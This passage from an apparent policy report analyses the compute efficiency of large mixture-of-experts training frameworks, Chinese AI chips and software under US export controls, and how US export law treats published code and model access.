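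90 × 197 billion = 18 teraFLOPs, or 2 per cent of peak

1,300 × 197 billion = 256 teraFLOPs, or 26 per cent of peak

The 26 per cent figure leaves out the core arithmetic of attention. For texts this long, attention would add about 90 per cent to the total if every layer compared each token with all earlier ones, using heads as wide as the model. The chips' actual utilisation may therefore have been considerably higher. The figure is still close to the 21 per cent that Reflection measured for Beam on newer chips, so EUROPA's work seems to have brought a very slow setup to a normal speed for an MoE model.

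That difference decides whether the project is possible. Ten copies of the model would fill 3,840 GPUs. If speed grew in proportion, training on 10 trillion tokens would take 335 days at the original speed and 23 days at the final one. JUPITER has about 24,000 GPUs, and 2.5 per cent of them for a year comes to 5.3 million GPU-hours. At 90 tokens per second, this would cover 1.7 trillion tokens, about an eighth of what Domyn used for a model with only 4 billion parameters. At 1,300 it would cover almost 25 trillion. (The prize also includes a share of EuroHPC's other machines, most of which have older chips.)

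The 23-day estimate is optimistic. In tests on other clusters, frameworks kept 96 to 98.5 per cent of their speed per GPU when the number of GPUs rose four- or eightfold, but at least some of those clusters had much faster links than JUPITER. Crashes would also lengthen the run, from 23 days to 30 if EUROPA lost as large a share of its time as Reflection did. The run would also need 3,840 GPUs, which is 16 per cent of JUPITER, a machine that hundreds of projects share.

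The consortium has not announced a full training run, and the model it plans to release is smaller than the one it tested. 葉 (2026), in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, reports a planned size of about 500 billion parameters and a release in 2027. Domyn's finished 4-billion-parameter model, released in October, was trained on 13 trillion tokens on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo.

### How fast the public frameworks can go

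Developers with more conventional clusters can start from better-tuned code. In March 2026 Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reported 1,048 teraFLOPs per GPU on the GB200 and 1,233 on the GB300 for a model with DeepSeek-V3's design. The paper also explains why such models need so much tuning. In Nvidia's measurements, matrix multiplication took about 70 per cent of the running time for Llama 3 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, but less than half for DeepSeek-V3, where many small operations took most of the rest. Without optimization, moving tokens between experts can take up to 60 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's training time.

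NVIDIA later raised the GB300 figure to 1,648 teraFLOPs, using 256 GPUs, and attributed a 1.5-fold gain over six months to software. It also claims about three times the speed of the previous generation, but that comparison uses an early GB200 result of 606 teraFLOPs. The speedup is 1.6 times when the baseline is the 1,048 teraFLOPs in NVIDIA's own March report.

At 1,648 teraFLOPs per GPU, processing DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would take about 550,000 GPU-hours, excluding attention and interruptions. DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s for all of the model's training. Nvidia was also only testing speed and did not train a new DeepSeek-V3.

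TorchTitan was much slower at first. PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training* describes a test with the cloud company Nebius on 256 B200s. The standard version processed 651 tokens per second per chip when training DeepSeek-V3. DeepEP, DeepSeek's communication library, raised this to 859, and using one-byte numbers for the experts' multiplications raised it to 918. By the 6ND rule, 918 tokens per second is about 204 teraFLOPs per chip. This is roughly a fifth of what Megatron Core reached on similar chips and less than EUROPA got from an older chip.

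Chip makers have since done much of this work for the public frameworks. Nvidia says its engineers made TorchTitan about six times as fast on the GB300, and JAX nearly ten times as fast in six months. PyTorch reports that new kernels made DeepSeek-V3 training with TorchTitan 2.77 times as fast on AMD's MI325X. So gains of EUROPA's size are not unusual when experts first tune a general framework for a new model and machine, and they depend as much on how slow the untuned code was as on how fast the tuned code is.

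### Other builders

Some developers outside the leading labs have finished large runs with this code, while others have only timed it:

| Model | Parameters (active) | Training framework | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam, Reflection AI | 501 billion (23.4 billion) | Unicron, based on Megatron-LM | 23.8 trillion tokens |
| Trinity Large, Arcee AI | 400 billion (13 billion) | TorchTitan | 17 trillion tokens |
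| Mula-220B, Intel | 220 billion (10 billion) | Optimus, Intel's own | 100 billion tokens |
| EUROPA's test model | 951.9 billion (32.8 billion) | TorchTitan | Speed test |
| Ai2's test model | 1.2 trillion | Olmo-core 3 | Speed test |

Trinity Large, from the American startup Arcee AI, is the best evidence that TorchTitan can support a large training run from start to finish. According to the programme of PyTorch Conference Europe (2026), the developers used TorchTitan for the entire pretraining, on more than 2,000 GPUs. By the 6ND rule, the run took 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 40 per cent of Beam's. A talk listed as AI Council's *Trinity* covers what broke when the developers first tried Muon at scale, and a new method of balancing the experts' work that they developed because the usual one did not satisfy them.

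Intel's Mula models show that a model with more parameters can take less computation to train. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained them on Aurora, an American supercomputer with Intel's GPUs, using their own framework. They trained Mula-220B on so few tokens that it took only about 6 × 10²¹ operations. A smaller Mula model, with 7 billion parameters of which 1 billion are active, took four times as many because they trained it on 4 trillion tokens.

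Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, presents Ai2's framework as a way to scale mixture-of-experts (MoE) training into the trillion-parameter range. AI Founders' *Ai2's "Trillion-Parameter" MoE Stack Never Trained a Trillion-Parameter Model* (2026) points out that the 1.2-trillion-parameter test used random routers. A random router spreads tokens almost evenly, so the test avoided the overloaded experts that make real training harder.

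Marin found ready-made code insufficient while preparing its largest model. According to Wojdyla (2026), *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, the team first planned a model with 360 billion parameters, the most it could fit on one rack of 64 working GPUs with FSDP alone. About 97 per cent of the weights belonged to experts. With expert parallelism, each GPU no longer had to gather those weights, which made room for 535 billion parameters with the same 23 billion active.

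Marin tried public mixture-of-experts kernels and then wrote its own. Its kernel gives each expert a fixed number of places for tokens and drops any that do not fit. This makes the GPU's work predictable, but a dropped token is not processed by that expert in that layer. In the actual training run, the kernel dropped 3.4 per cent of token-to-expert assignments, and Marin reached a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 21.5 per cent.

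### How much skill the code leaves out

EUROPA's result supports two opposite conclusions about public code. One is that public code provides most of the software needed, and a capable team with a supercomputer can do the rest. The consortium did not have to invent a way to divide a model, a communication library or attention kernels, because TorchTitan and PyTorch supplied them, and it could modify them without replacing them.

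But the same code initially ran at 2 per cent of the chips' peak speed. At that speed, a team would have needed 31 million GPU-hours to train on 10 trillion tokens, many times the allocation it had won. To speed it up, someone had to work out that an optimizer was causing needless traffic and that two streams were each holding memory the other could have used. The setting that freed 14 GiB was in public code, but a team had to understand why it was needed to benefit from it.

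EUROPA also had experience with large models. The challenge required applicants to have already developed models with more than 100 billion parameters, according to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*. The case is therefore a poor test of what a newcomer could do with TorchTitan. The requirement also fits Cottier's 2022 finding that expertise was the main obstacle after compute.

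Other users describe the same kind of work. The American startup Nous Research trains its models with a heavily modified version of TorchTitan, to which it has added Muon and its own reinforcement learning system. Its *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* remarks that debugging sessions and "2 AM fixes" seldom make it into polished papers. Thomas van Osch, who helps train the 9- and 32-billion-parameter models of the European project OpenEuroLLM, has the half-joking title of "model babysitter". The project's account of the training includes a chapter on what to do when the loss starts to rise.

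Some of this knowledge spreads through teaching. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), presented at a summer course in August 2026, offered people already familiar with supercomputers "do-this-not-that" lessons from runs on Aurora, along with a version of TorchTitan adapted to Intel's chips.

The second conclusion, though, seems to overstate what will remain scarce. Once EUROPA's improvements are in TorchTitan, the next GH200 owner may not need to discover them again, just as users of Megatron-LM inherited Nvidia's methods in 2021. The released code does not transfer the ability to find the next bottleneck on a different machine or with a different model. That ability mattered most on JUPITER because of its slow links and small CPU memory. Someone who rents standard Nvidia racks and trains a well-known design can rely more on tuning that Nvidia has already done.

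### Large models that are not the best models

South Korea's national model project allows a comparison of size with quality, because four teams built models for the same evaluation in the summer of 2026. All four published their weights. 서 (2026), in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*, gives the sizes, and 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, give the scores:

| Model | Parameters (active) | Benchmarks, out of 40 | Experts and users, out of 60 | Total |
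| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-EXAONE 2.0, LG AI Research | 750 billion (37 billion) | 20.6 | 48.4 | 69.0 |
| A.X K2, SK Telecom | 688 billion (33 billion) | 22.2 | 48.4 | 70.6 |
| Motif 3, Motif Technologies | 314 billion (13 billion) | 24.6 | 41.2 | 65.8 |
| Solar Open 2, Upstage | 250 billion (15 billion) | 22.7 | 47.2 | 69.9 |

The two largest models had the lowest benchmark scores. Motif 3 had the highest, with less than half as many parameters as either, but experts and users liked it least and the government dropped it from the project. A model of 750 billion parameters scored lower on standard tests than one a third as large, but the gaps in scores are small, and four models from four teams are too few to show that size is useless.

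LG's research co-head, Lim Woo-hyung, defended the company's choice to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*, saying that LG needed a much larger model to compete with the best and would build on the know-how it had gained. The government apparently considers the existing project insufficient. It plans a separate 4.7 trillion won programme for frontier models from March 2027, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

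A frontier model also needs good data, many smaller experiments to choose its design, and a lot of computing after pretraining. Reflection used about 7.1 million GPU-hours on Beam's reinforcement learning alone. That is more than a 2.5 per cent share of JUPITER would provide in a year, and Reflection's GPUs were newer. Domyn is trying to get more chips of its own. In August it raised about $1.1 billion, roughly 90 per cent of it debt, to expand a supercomputer in southern Italy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*).

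## Efficient software under chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, expecting Chinese developers to fall behind without them. Two years later DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the rule, and many people concluded that efficient software had made the controls ineffective. Huawei and DeepSeek have since published much of the software for running large models on Chinese chips. This software has made those chips far more useful, especially for serving, but Chinese developers are still short of computing power.

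### What the rules limited

The 2022 rule set one threshold for a chip's arithmetic speed and another for its links to other chips. A chip needed an export licence only if it reached both. The rule measured arithmetic speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number, and set the threshold at 4,800. Nvidia's H100 does 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its score is

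989 × 16 = 15,824

The threshold for links was 600 GB per second, and the H100's carry 900. Nvidia could keep the arithmetic speed if it slowed the links, and it did this in the H800. (Links between servers run through separate network cards, which stayed as fast as before.)

In October 2023 the US government removed the threshold for the speed of links between chips and set limits on arithmetic speed alone, including speed per square millimetre of chip. This ended sales of the H800 to China. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has fast links but very low arithmetic speed.

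| Chip | TeraFLOPs with two-byte numbers | Links between chips, GB per second | Memory speed, TB per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 4.0 |

The H20 is poor for training but good for generating answers, because decoding spends most of its time reading memory. In April 2025 the US government began requiring export licences for the H20 too, and in July it agreed to grant them.

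### DeepSeek-V3 on slower links

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers avoided tensor parallelism, which would have put the heaviest traffic on the links Nvidia had slowed. Instead, they fitted the model into memory with pipeline stages, expert parallelism and sharded optimizer states. DualPipe and the communication kernels later published as DeepEP overlapped most of the remaining transfers with computation. Communication used 20 of the 132 processors on each H800, which reduced the capacity available for arithmetic.

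According to DeepSeek's technical report, pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 54 days. Adapting the model to longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and the final stages took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million GPU-hours is the basis for the $5.6 million figure that made headlines in January 2025. DeepSeek stated that the figure left out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the reinforcement learning that later produced R1. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a new model. If that held for DeepSeek-V3, the whole project took at least about 14 million GPU-hours.

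Meta reported using 30.84 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3 took, on a similar amount of text. Llama also uses 11 times as many parameters for each token, 405 billion compared with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion. By the 6ND rule, both companies got about 340 teraFLOPs of useful work out of each chip, or 35 per cent of its peak with two-byte numbers. DeepSeek's software therefore made up for the slower links between its chips, helped by one-byte arithmetic, which Meta did not use in training. But the elevenfold saving in chip-hours came from the model's design, which any developer with H100s could copy.

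Software can hide a slow link by giving the GPU other work while it waits, but it can't make up for the H20's lower arithmetic speed in the same way. At the same 35 per cent of peak, pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H20s would have taken almost a year.

### Replacing CUDA

Chinese developers who can't buy enough Nvidia chips can turn to Huawei's Ascend series, but programs written for CUDA don't run on them. Huawei's platform, CANN, has its own language for kernels, Ascend C, and its own library for communication between chips, HCCL. In September 2025 Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, promised to publish most of CANN by the end of the year. He promised only open interfaces for the compiler, which translates programs into the chip's instructions.

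Published code was of limited use while few people knew how to program the chips. *AscendCraft* (2026), from researchers at Huawei and Nanjing University, lists the obstacles as specialised programming methods, few public examples and sparse documentation. DeepSeek had the engineers to overcome these and a strong reason to try. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the relationship as an exchange, because Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove that its chips can handle the best models and DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs.

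On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published Ascend versions of six components. DeepGEMM, DeepEP and FlashMLA were counterparts of the Nvidia code DeepSeek had released in February 2025. TileKernels covers vector arithmetic and memory operations, DeepSelect selects items from large sets of data, and TileLang is a language for writing kernels. 龙, in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, quotes DeepSeek's announcement that TileLang already handled most of the operations in training its V4 models, and that every TileLang kernel used in that training now had a fast Ascend version. DeepSeek also reported that the components came close to the hardware's limits in several important tests.

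### How one kernel runs on two kinds of chip

A team at Peking University started TileLang, and DeepSeek later adopted it for its production code. A TileLang program describes a computation as operations on tiles like those in FlashAttention. To multiply two large matrices, the programmer specifies the size of the tiles, the kind of memory that holds them and how many upcoming tiles the chip should load while it multiplies the current ones. According to 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*, this takes about 30 lines, compared with more than 500 in ordinary CUDA code.

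The compiler turns this description into a program for a particular chip. It replaces each tile multiplication with the chip's own instructions. On an Nvidia GPU these control the matrix units called tensor cores, and on an Ascend they are basic operations in Ascend C. The compiler also looks up the chip's specifications, rearranges the program to suit them, and adds data transfers and points where one part must wait for another. Finally, it produces code for the server's CPU to launch the work and code for the AI chip to carry it out. To support a new chip, developers write a new version of these chip-specific steps and keep the general code that loads and starts programs.

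Each processor in an Nvidia GPU has both matrix units and units for other arithmetic, while an Ascend chip puts these in separate matrix and vector cores. In the Ascend 950PR that Shan and Patel examined, every matrix core was grouped with two vector cores. Attention alternates between matrix multiplication and other arithmetic, so on this chip partial results have to pass between the two kinds of core.

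Someone still has to choose the tile size and how many tiles to keep in memory at once for each chip. Two tiles of 128 × 64 two-byte numbers take up 32 KB, so three such pairs take up 96 KB. A chip with less memory needs smaller or fewer tiles, while the same settings may leave memory unused on a chip with more.

Shan and Patel also measured how the number of blocks a task is split into affects memory delay on a 950PR with 56 vector cores. They timed a chain of memory reads in which each read depends on the one before. The delay was 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 blocks and 182 with 56, but 391 with 64. They think the last eight blocks had to wait for a second round. A kernel that divides its work into 64 equal parts, which might be a natural choice on other chips, could therefore take twice as long as necessary. Huawei also sells the 950 in versions with different numbers of cores and amounts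 of memory, so settings that suit one may not suit another. These tests covered only the Ascend chip, so they don't show how it compares with an Nvidia chip running the same program.

AMD's experience also suggests that developers often replace a portable kernel later. Shan and colleagues report that when AMD's engineers sped up DeepSeek V4 Pro on the MI355X, they first used a TileLang kernel for attention, then replaced it with one written in Triton. DeepSeek kept tuning its own Ascend code after the September release. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) reports that by late November, FlashMLA used 98.5 per cent of the chip's arithmetic speed in prefill and 86.1 per cent in decode. Better software can add very little to the prefill figure, so any remaining gap with a faster chip in that kernel comes from the hardware.

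### DeepInfer and serving on Ascend

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950, adding to DeepInfer, the engine it had partly released in October. The new code covers kernels, communication, memory management and scheduling. DeepSeek described it as the full source code in an announcement reprinted in 金融界's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026). But Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that the published version provides offline inference, which means running a prepared set of prompts. A company would need further software to answer live users.

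DeepSeek also published results from its own service alongside results for an unnamed competing chip. 赵 infers that the chip is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, since those are the only other chips on DeepInfer's hardware list. The response times come from 中华网's *华为昇腾概念股14股涨停 开源代码推动市场反应* (2026), and the competing chip's prefill speed comes from 大G看科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (2026).

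| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median time to first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second for each answer | 138 | 239 |
| New input tokens per second per chip | 26,000 | 78,000 |
| Revenue per chip-hour | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan |

A user would hardly notice the difference in waiting time, and 138 tokens per second is far faster than people read. But the rival chip does 2.7 times as much paid work for the operator.

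The figures come from a two-hour sample of one model on one type of machine, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The revenue figure assumes off-peak prices and 80 per cent load, and it doesn't subtract costs. 大G看科技 notes that Ascend is cheaper only if an hour on it costs less than 37 per cent of an hour on the rival. According to 雷峰网, Bloomberg has reported that DeepSeek ordered at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for $2.56 billion, or at most $16,000 each. On purchase price alone, Ascend would be the better buy if the rival cost more than $43,000, though a company that can't legally import the rival can't choose between them.

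Caching makes the weaker chip more profitable. The average request had about 98,000 input tokens, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives a cache-hit rate of 97.2 per cent. The chip has to process only the other 2.8 per cent, so its 26,000 new tokens per second become

26,030 ÷ 0.028 = 929,600

tokens per second with cached text included. By the calculation of 大G看科技, a fully loaded chip would earn 94 yuan an hour from input if all the text were new, and 159 yuan at this hit rate. The extra revenue depends on storage, which the controls on AI chips don't cover, and on users who send mostly the same text again.

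钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* reports that the Ascend chip has about 18 per cent of its rival's arithmetic speed on paper but achieved about 37 per cent of its performance. The article credits software with narrowing the gap. Some of the narrowing may have a simpler explanation, because serving also depends on memory, and Cunningham puts Nvidia's GB300 only about two to one ahead of the 950DT in memory. 钛媒体 also reports that the gap between the chips grew from 7 per cent with 8 users to 64 per cent with 256, as one would expect if arithmetic matters more as the batch grows. The Ascend chip therefore compares best with its rival when serving few users, which is also the most expensive way to run any chip.

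### Training on Ascend

Training depends more on arithmetic than serving does, and during training a fault in one chip can stop thousands of others. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does 2.9 to 3.3 times as much work as an Ascend 950DT in serving, but about eight to ten times as much in training. Cunningham calculated these figures from specifications and published results rather than by testing the two chips side by side. The serving estimate is at least close to the ratio of 2.7 that DeepSeek later published for a slightly older rival chip.

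Reinforcement learning falls between the two, since the model spends most of its time generating answers. According to the Shenzhen government, a Huawei-led team has already done later-stage training of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 older Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team adjusted all the parameters, which requires much more memory than serving, but this stage of training can be tiny compared with pretraining.

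The best evidence that pretraining can work on Chinese chips is LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active. Meituan reported training it on more than 50,000 Chinese chips and more than 35 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, the run took about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Meituan did not name the chip but said it had less memory than an H800, which led Cunningham to suspect Huawei's older 910B or something similar. Meituan's engineers divided the work in six ways, one of them specifically for a very large table of token patterns, and reported that they never had to return to an earlier saved state.

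Meituan published neither the length of the run nor its MFU. Cunningham estimates 33 days, assuming an MFU of 30 per cent, which Huawei had reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The estimate would be too low if 50,000 chips were less efficient than 6,000. Outside tests place LongCat near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the strongest models.

DeepSeek has not shown that it can pretrain on Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters reported that DeepSeek did some of V4's training on Huawei chips, but that could mean only the later stages. In September 2026 雷峰网 reported that DeepSeek still trained mainly on Nvidia chips and wanted the 160,000 Ascends mostly for serving. It also cited a report in The Information that Liang Wenfeng had told investors training on Chinese chips was one of the company's biggest bets and had to succeed.

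DeepSeek's engineers can reuse the TileLang kernels for this, but they also have to replace every call to Nvidia's libraries in the training framework. The communication calls are the riskiest to replace because Huawei's HCCL and Nvidia's NCCL differ in their interfaces, speed at different transfer sizes and fault handling. 雷峰网 warns that one badly adapted operation could spoil an entire run without an error message. A similar fault in a serving engine would produce wrong answers that engineers could spot and fix the same day, but a training run might lose weeks.

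### Whether efficiency defeats the controls

The case against the controls is that they only make Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek worked around the H800's limited links, and Meituan made up for weak chips by using more of them. Cunningham concludes that export controls slow developers down and raise their costs, but may increasingly affect how they design models and clusters rather than whether they can build them. Liu Dingding, a Chinese industry analyst, went further, telling Chu of the state-run Global Times that running models on domestic chips had become "fully viable" and that Nvidia would have to cut its prices or get its sales restrictions eased.

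Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, provide a reply, though their paper predates DeepSeek-V3 and concerns AI developers in general. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on computing, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either kind of progress has an access effect, which lets people reach a given performance for less money. It also has a performance effect, which lets people who spend as much as before reach a higher performance. Developers with little computing power benefit from the first, but those with the most benefit from the second and usually stay ahead.

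Suppose a small cluster can do 3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, about as many as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took, and a large cluster can do ten times as many. Training a model with a certain capability takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, or nine months on the small cluster and 27 days on the large one. A new method then cuts the arithmetic for any model to a third. The small cluster now needs only three months, which may make an impractical project practical. But the large cluster needs only nine days, and in three months it can train a model that would previously have taken it nine months. That model would take the small cluster two and a half years even with the new method. Both clusters have improved threefold, so the large one still has ten times as much computing power.

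If the owner of the small cluster keeps an improved method secret, the large cluster's advantage falls from ten to about three. DeepSeek instead published its methods, and American companies such as Reflection use them. Pilz and colleagues note that developers with large budgets also hire many researchers and increasingly keep their discoveries private, which widens the gap. They expect a leader's advantage to shrink where better performance no longer makes a model more useful. That could happen in some everyday uses long before it happens in research or cyber operations.

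DeepSeek's Ascend code raises the usable computing power of Chinese companies but not of their American rivals, which have no Ascend chips to run it on. It is therefore an exception to the assumption that everyone shares in an improvement, and it counters the export controls better than DeepSeek's work on the H800 did. Its effect still depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

That supply has been a problem. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it warned that the model's throughput would be limited until Huawei shipped Ascend 950 systems in large numbers in the second half of the year. V4 could run on Ascend from the day of its release, so software was not the obstacle. SemiAnalysis had forecast that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI chip,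 would come to limit Huawei's production. The American controls also restrict Huawei's access to chip-making equipment.

Moonshot depends on chips outside China. Chinese labs have rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them, but a US rule of November 2026 restricts this. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. Moonshot has an interest in making the rule sound harmful, but the prediction is plausible. Cunningham estimates that a training run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and could in theory take five on the same number of GB300s. Moonshot could still train the model, but the many experiments before such a run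 would also take longer.

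## What export law can reach once code is public, 2025 to 2026

At the start of 2025, US export law covered advanced AI chips and was about to cover the weights of the largest closed models, but it did not cover code that anyone could download. Since then the government has dropped the control on weights, treated the use of two models as an export, and restricted the supply of computing power to Chinese companies. None of these changes affects published training and serving code, though a company that offers the same know-how privately may need a licence.

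### What counts as published

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software from the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a website open to everyone is enough. Authors may also send an algorithm or dataset to a foreign co-author or reviewer before publication, if they intend to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it.

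Megatron-LM and vLLM pass this test easily. Meta's OPT-175B weights probably would not have, because researchers had to apply for them. *Open and controlled* (2026), by the French consultancy inno3, points out that private branches of a public program remain under the EAR. Reflection's Unicron, which started from Megatron-LM, is therefore covered even though Megatron-LM is not.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, public source code that uses standard cryptography is outside the EAR, but anyone who publishes code with non-standard cryptography must email the government the code's internet address. The EAR also cover some files that anyone can download, including, since 2020, files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm.

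### Posting, emailing, advising and renting

Suppose an American company has software that would help a Chinese developer train a model. The legal position depends on how the company provides the help:

| What the company does | Position under the EAR |
| --- | --- |
| Posts the code publicly | Not covered, whoever downloads it |
| Emails unpublished code to China | An export, which may need a licence |
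| Helps the developer tune its own code | Covered if staff pass on controlled information that is not public |
| Rents the developer chips | Traditionally not an export, but restricted above a certain size since November 2026 |

These definitions come mostly from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the type of software, the country, the recipient and the intended use. The US government put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, so American companies need a licence to supply it with any technology covered by the EAR. An engineer who emails Huawei an unpublished kernel needs a licence, but if the company posts the same kernel on a public website, Huawei can download it. Showing unpublished source code to a foreign colleague in California also counts as an export, called a deemed export.

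Technical help is harder to classify because a conversation can release controlled technology. An engineer who explains a public manual or a published kernel releases nothing subject to the EAR, but unpublished details of how a controlled chip works could be covered.

A dispute over Nvidia and DeepSeek in January 2026 concerned this kind of help. Reuters reported on a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick from John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China. Moolenaar cited Nvidia records from 2024 as evidence that its staff had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently, and alleged that China's military later used the models. He acknowledged that there had been no public sign of military use at the time, and that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary customer entitled to standard support. Nvidia replied that China's military had plenty of domestic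 chips and that depending on American technology would make no sense for it.

The reply dealt with military demand for chips, but the legal question is what Nvidia's engineers told DeepSeek. If they explained features of Megatron-LM, they were discussing public code. If they described undocumented behaviour of the H800, they may have released controlled technology, even though Nvidia could legally sell the chip itself to China until October 2023. DeepSeek published many of its own optimisations in February 2025, but that would not retroactively make a 2024 exchange public.

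### The control on closed weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added model weights to the Commerce Department's export control list under a new entry, ECCN 4E091. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold was about twice what the most advanced models of the time had used, and about 30 times what DeepSeek-V3 had used.

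The rule left out open weights because, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, nobody can in practice contain a model's distribution after publication. A company that privately improved an open model could still come under the rule if the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of the total training. For example, if a company added 4 × 10²⁵ operations to an open model trained with 8 × 10²⁵, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶. The rule would cover the company's version because the added training exceeds both 2.5 × 10²⁵ and a quarter of the total, which is 3 × 10²⁵.

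The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open model. Each stronger open release could therefore free some closed models from control. The category covered only weights, so a developer could publish the framework used to train a controlled model.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced two days before the May 2025 deadline that it would not enforce it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's watchdog agency, found that the rule was still legally in effect. The November 2026 rule on computing power removed ECCN 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

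### Using a model as an export

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Reddie reports that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. The order applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

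In a letter on 26 June, the department lifted the Mythos 5 requirement for a list of trusted partners and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The letter did not address Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The law firm says the department's position is new in two ways. The government had not previously treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item. It had also told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had it already. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

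Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is also sceptical that access to a model counts as an export, because a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The department might argue that a foreign lab could use many answers to train a copy. But the regulations do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes recover the source code from it. The essay suggests that Anthropic could also claim the exclusion for published software. That defence seems weaker, because Anthropic sold access to the models but kept the models private.

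The order named two models and no infrastructure code, but its reasoning could affect services built on private code. Customers of Thinking Machines' Tinker, for instance, use the company's training software remotely without receiving it. If using a model remotely counts as an export, using that software might too. Mayer Brown also warns that, on a broad reading, companies could need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure. None of this would apply to someone who downloads TorchTitan and runs it on their own chips.

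### Restricting computing power

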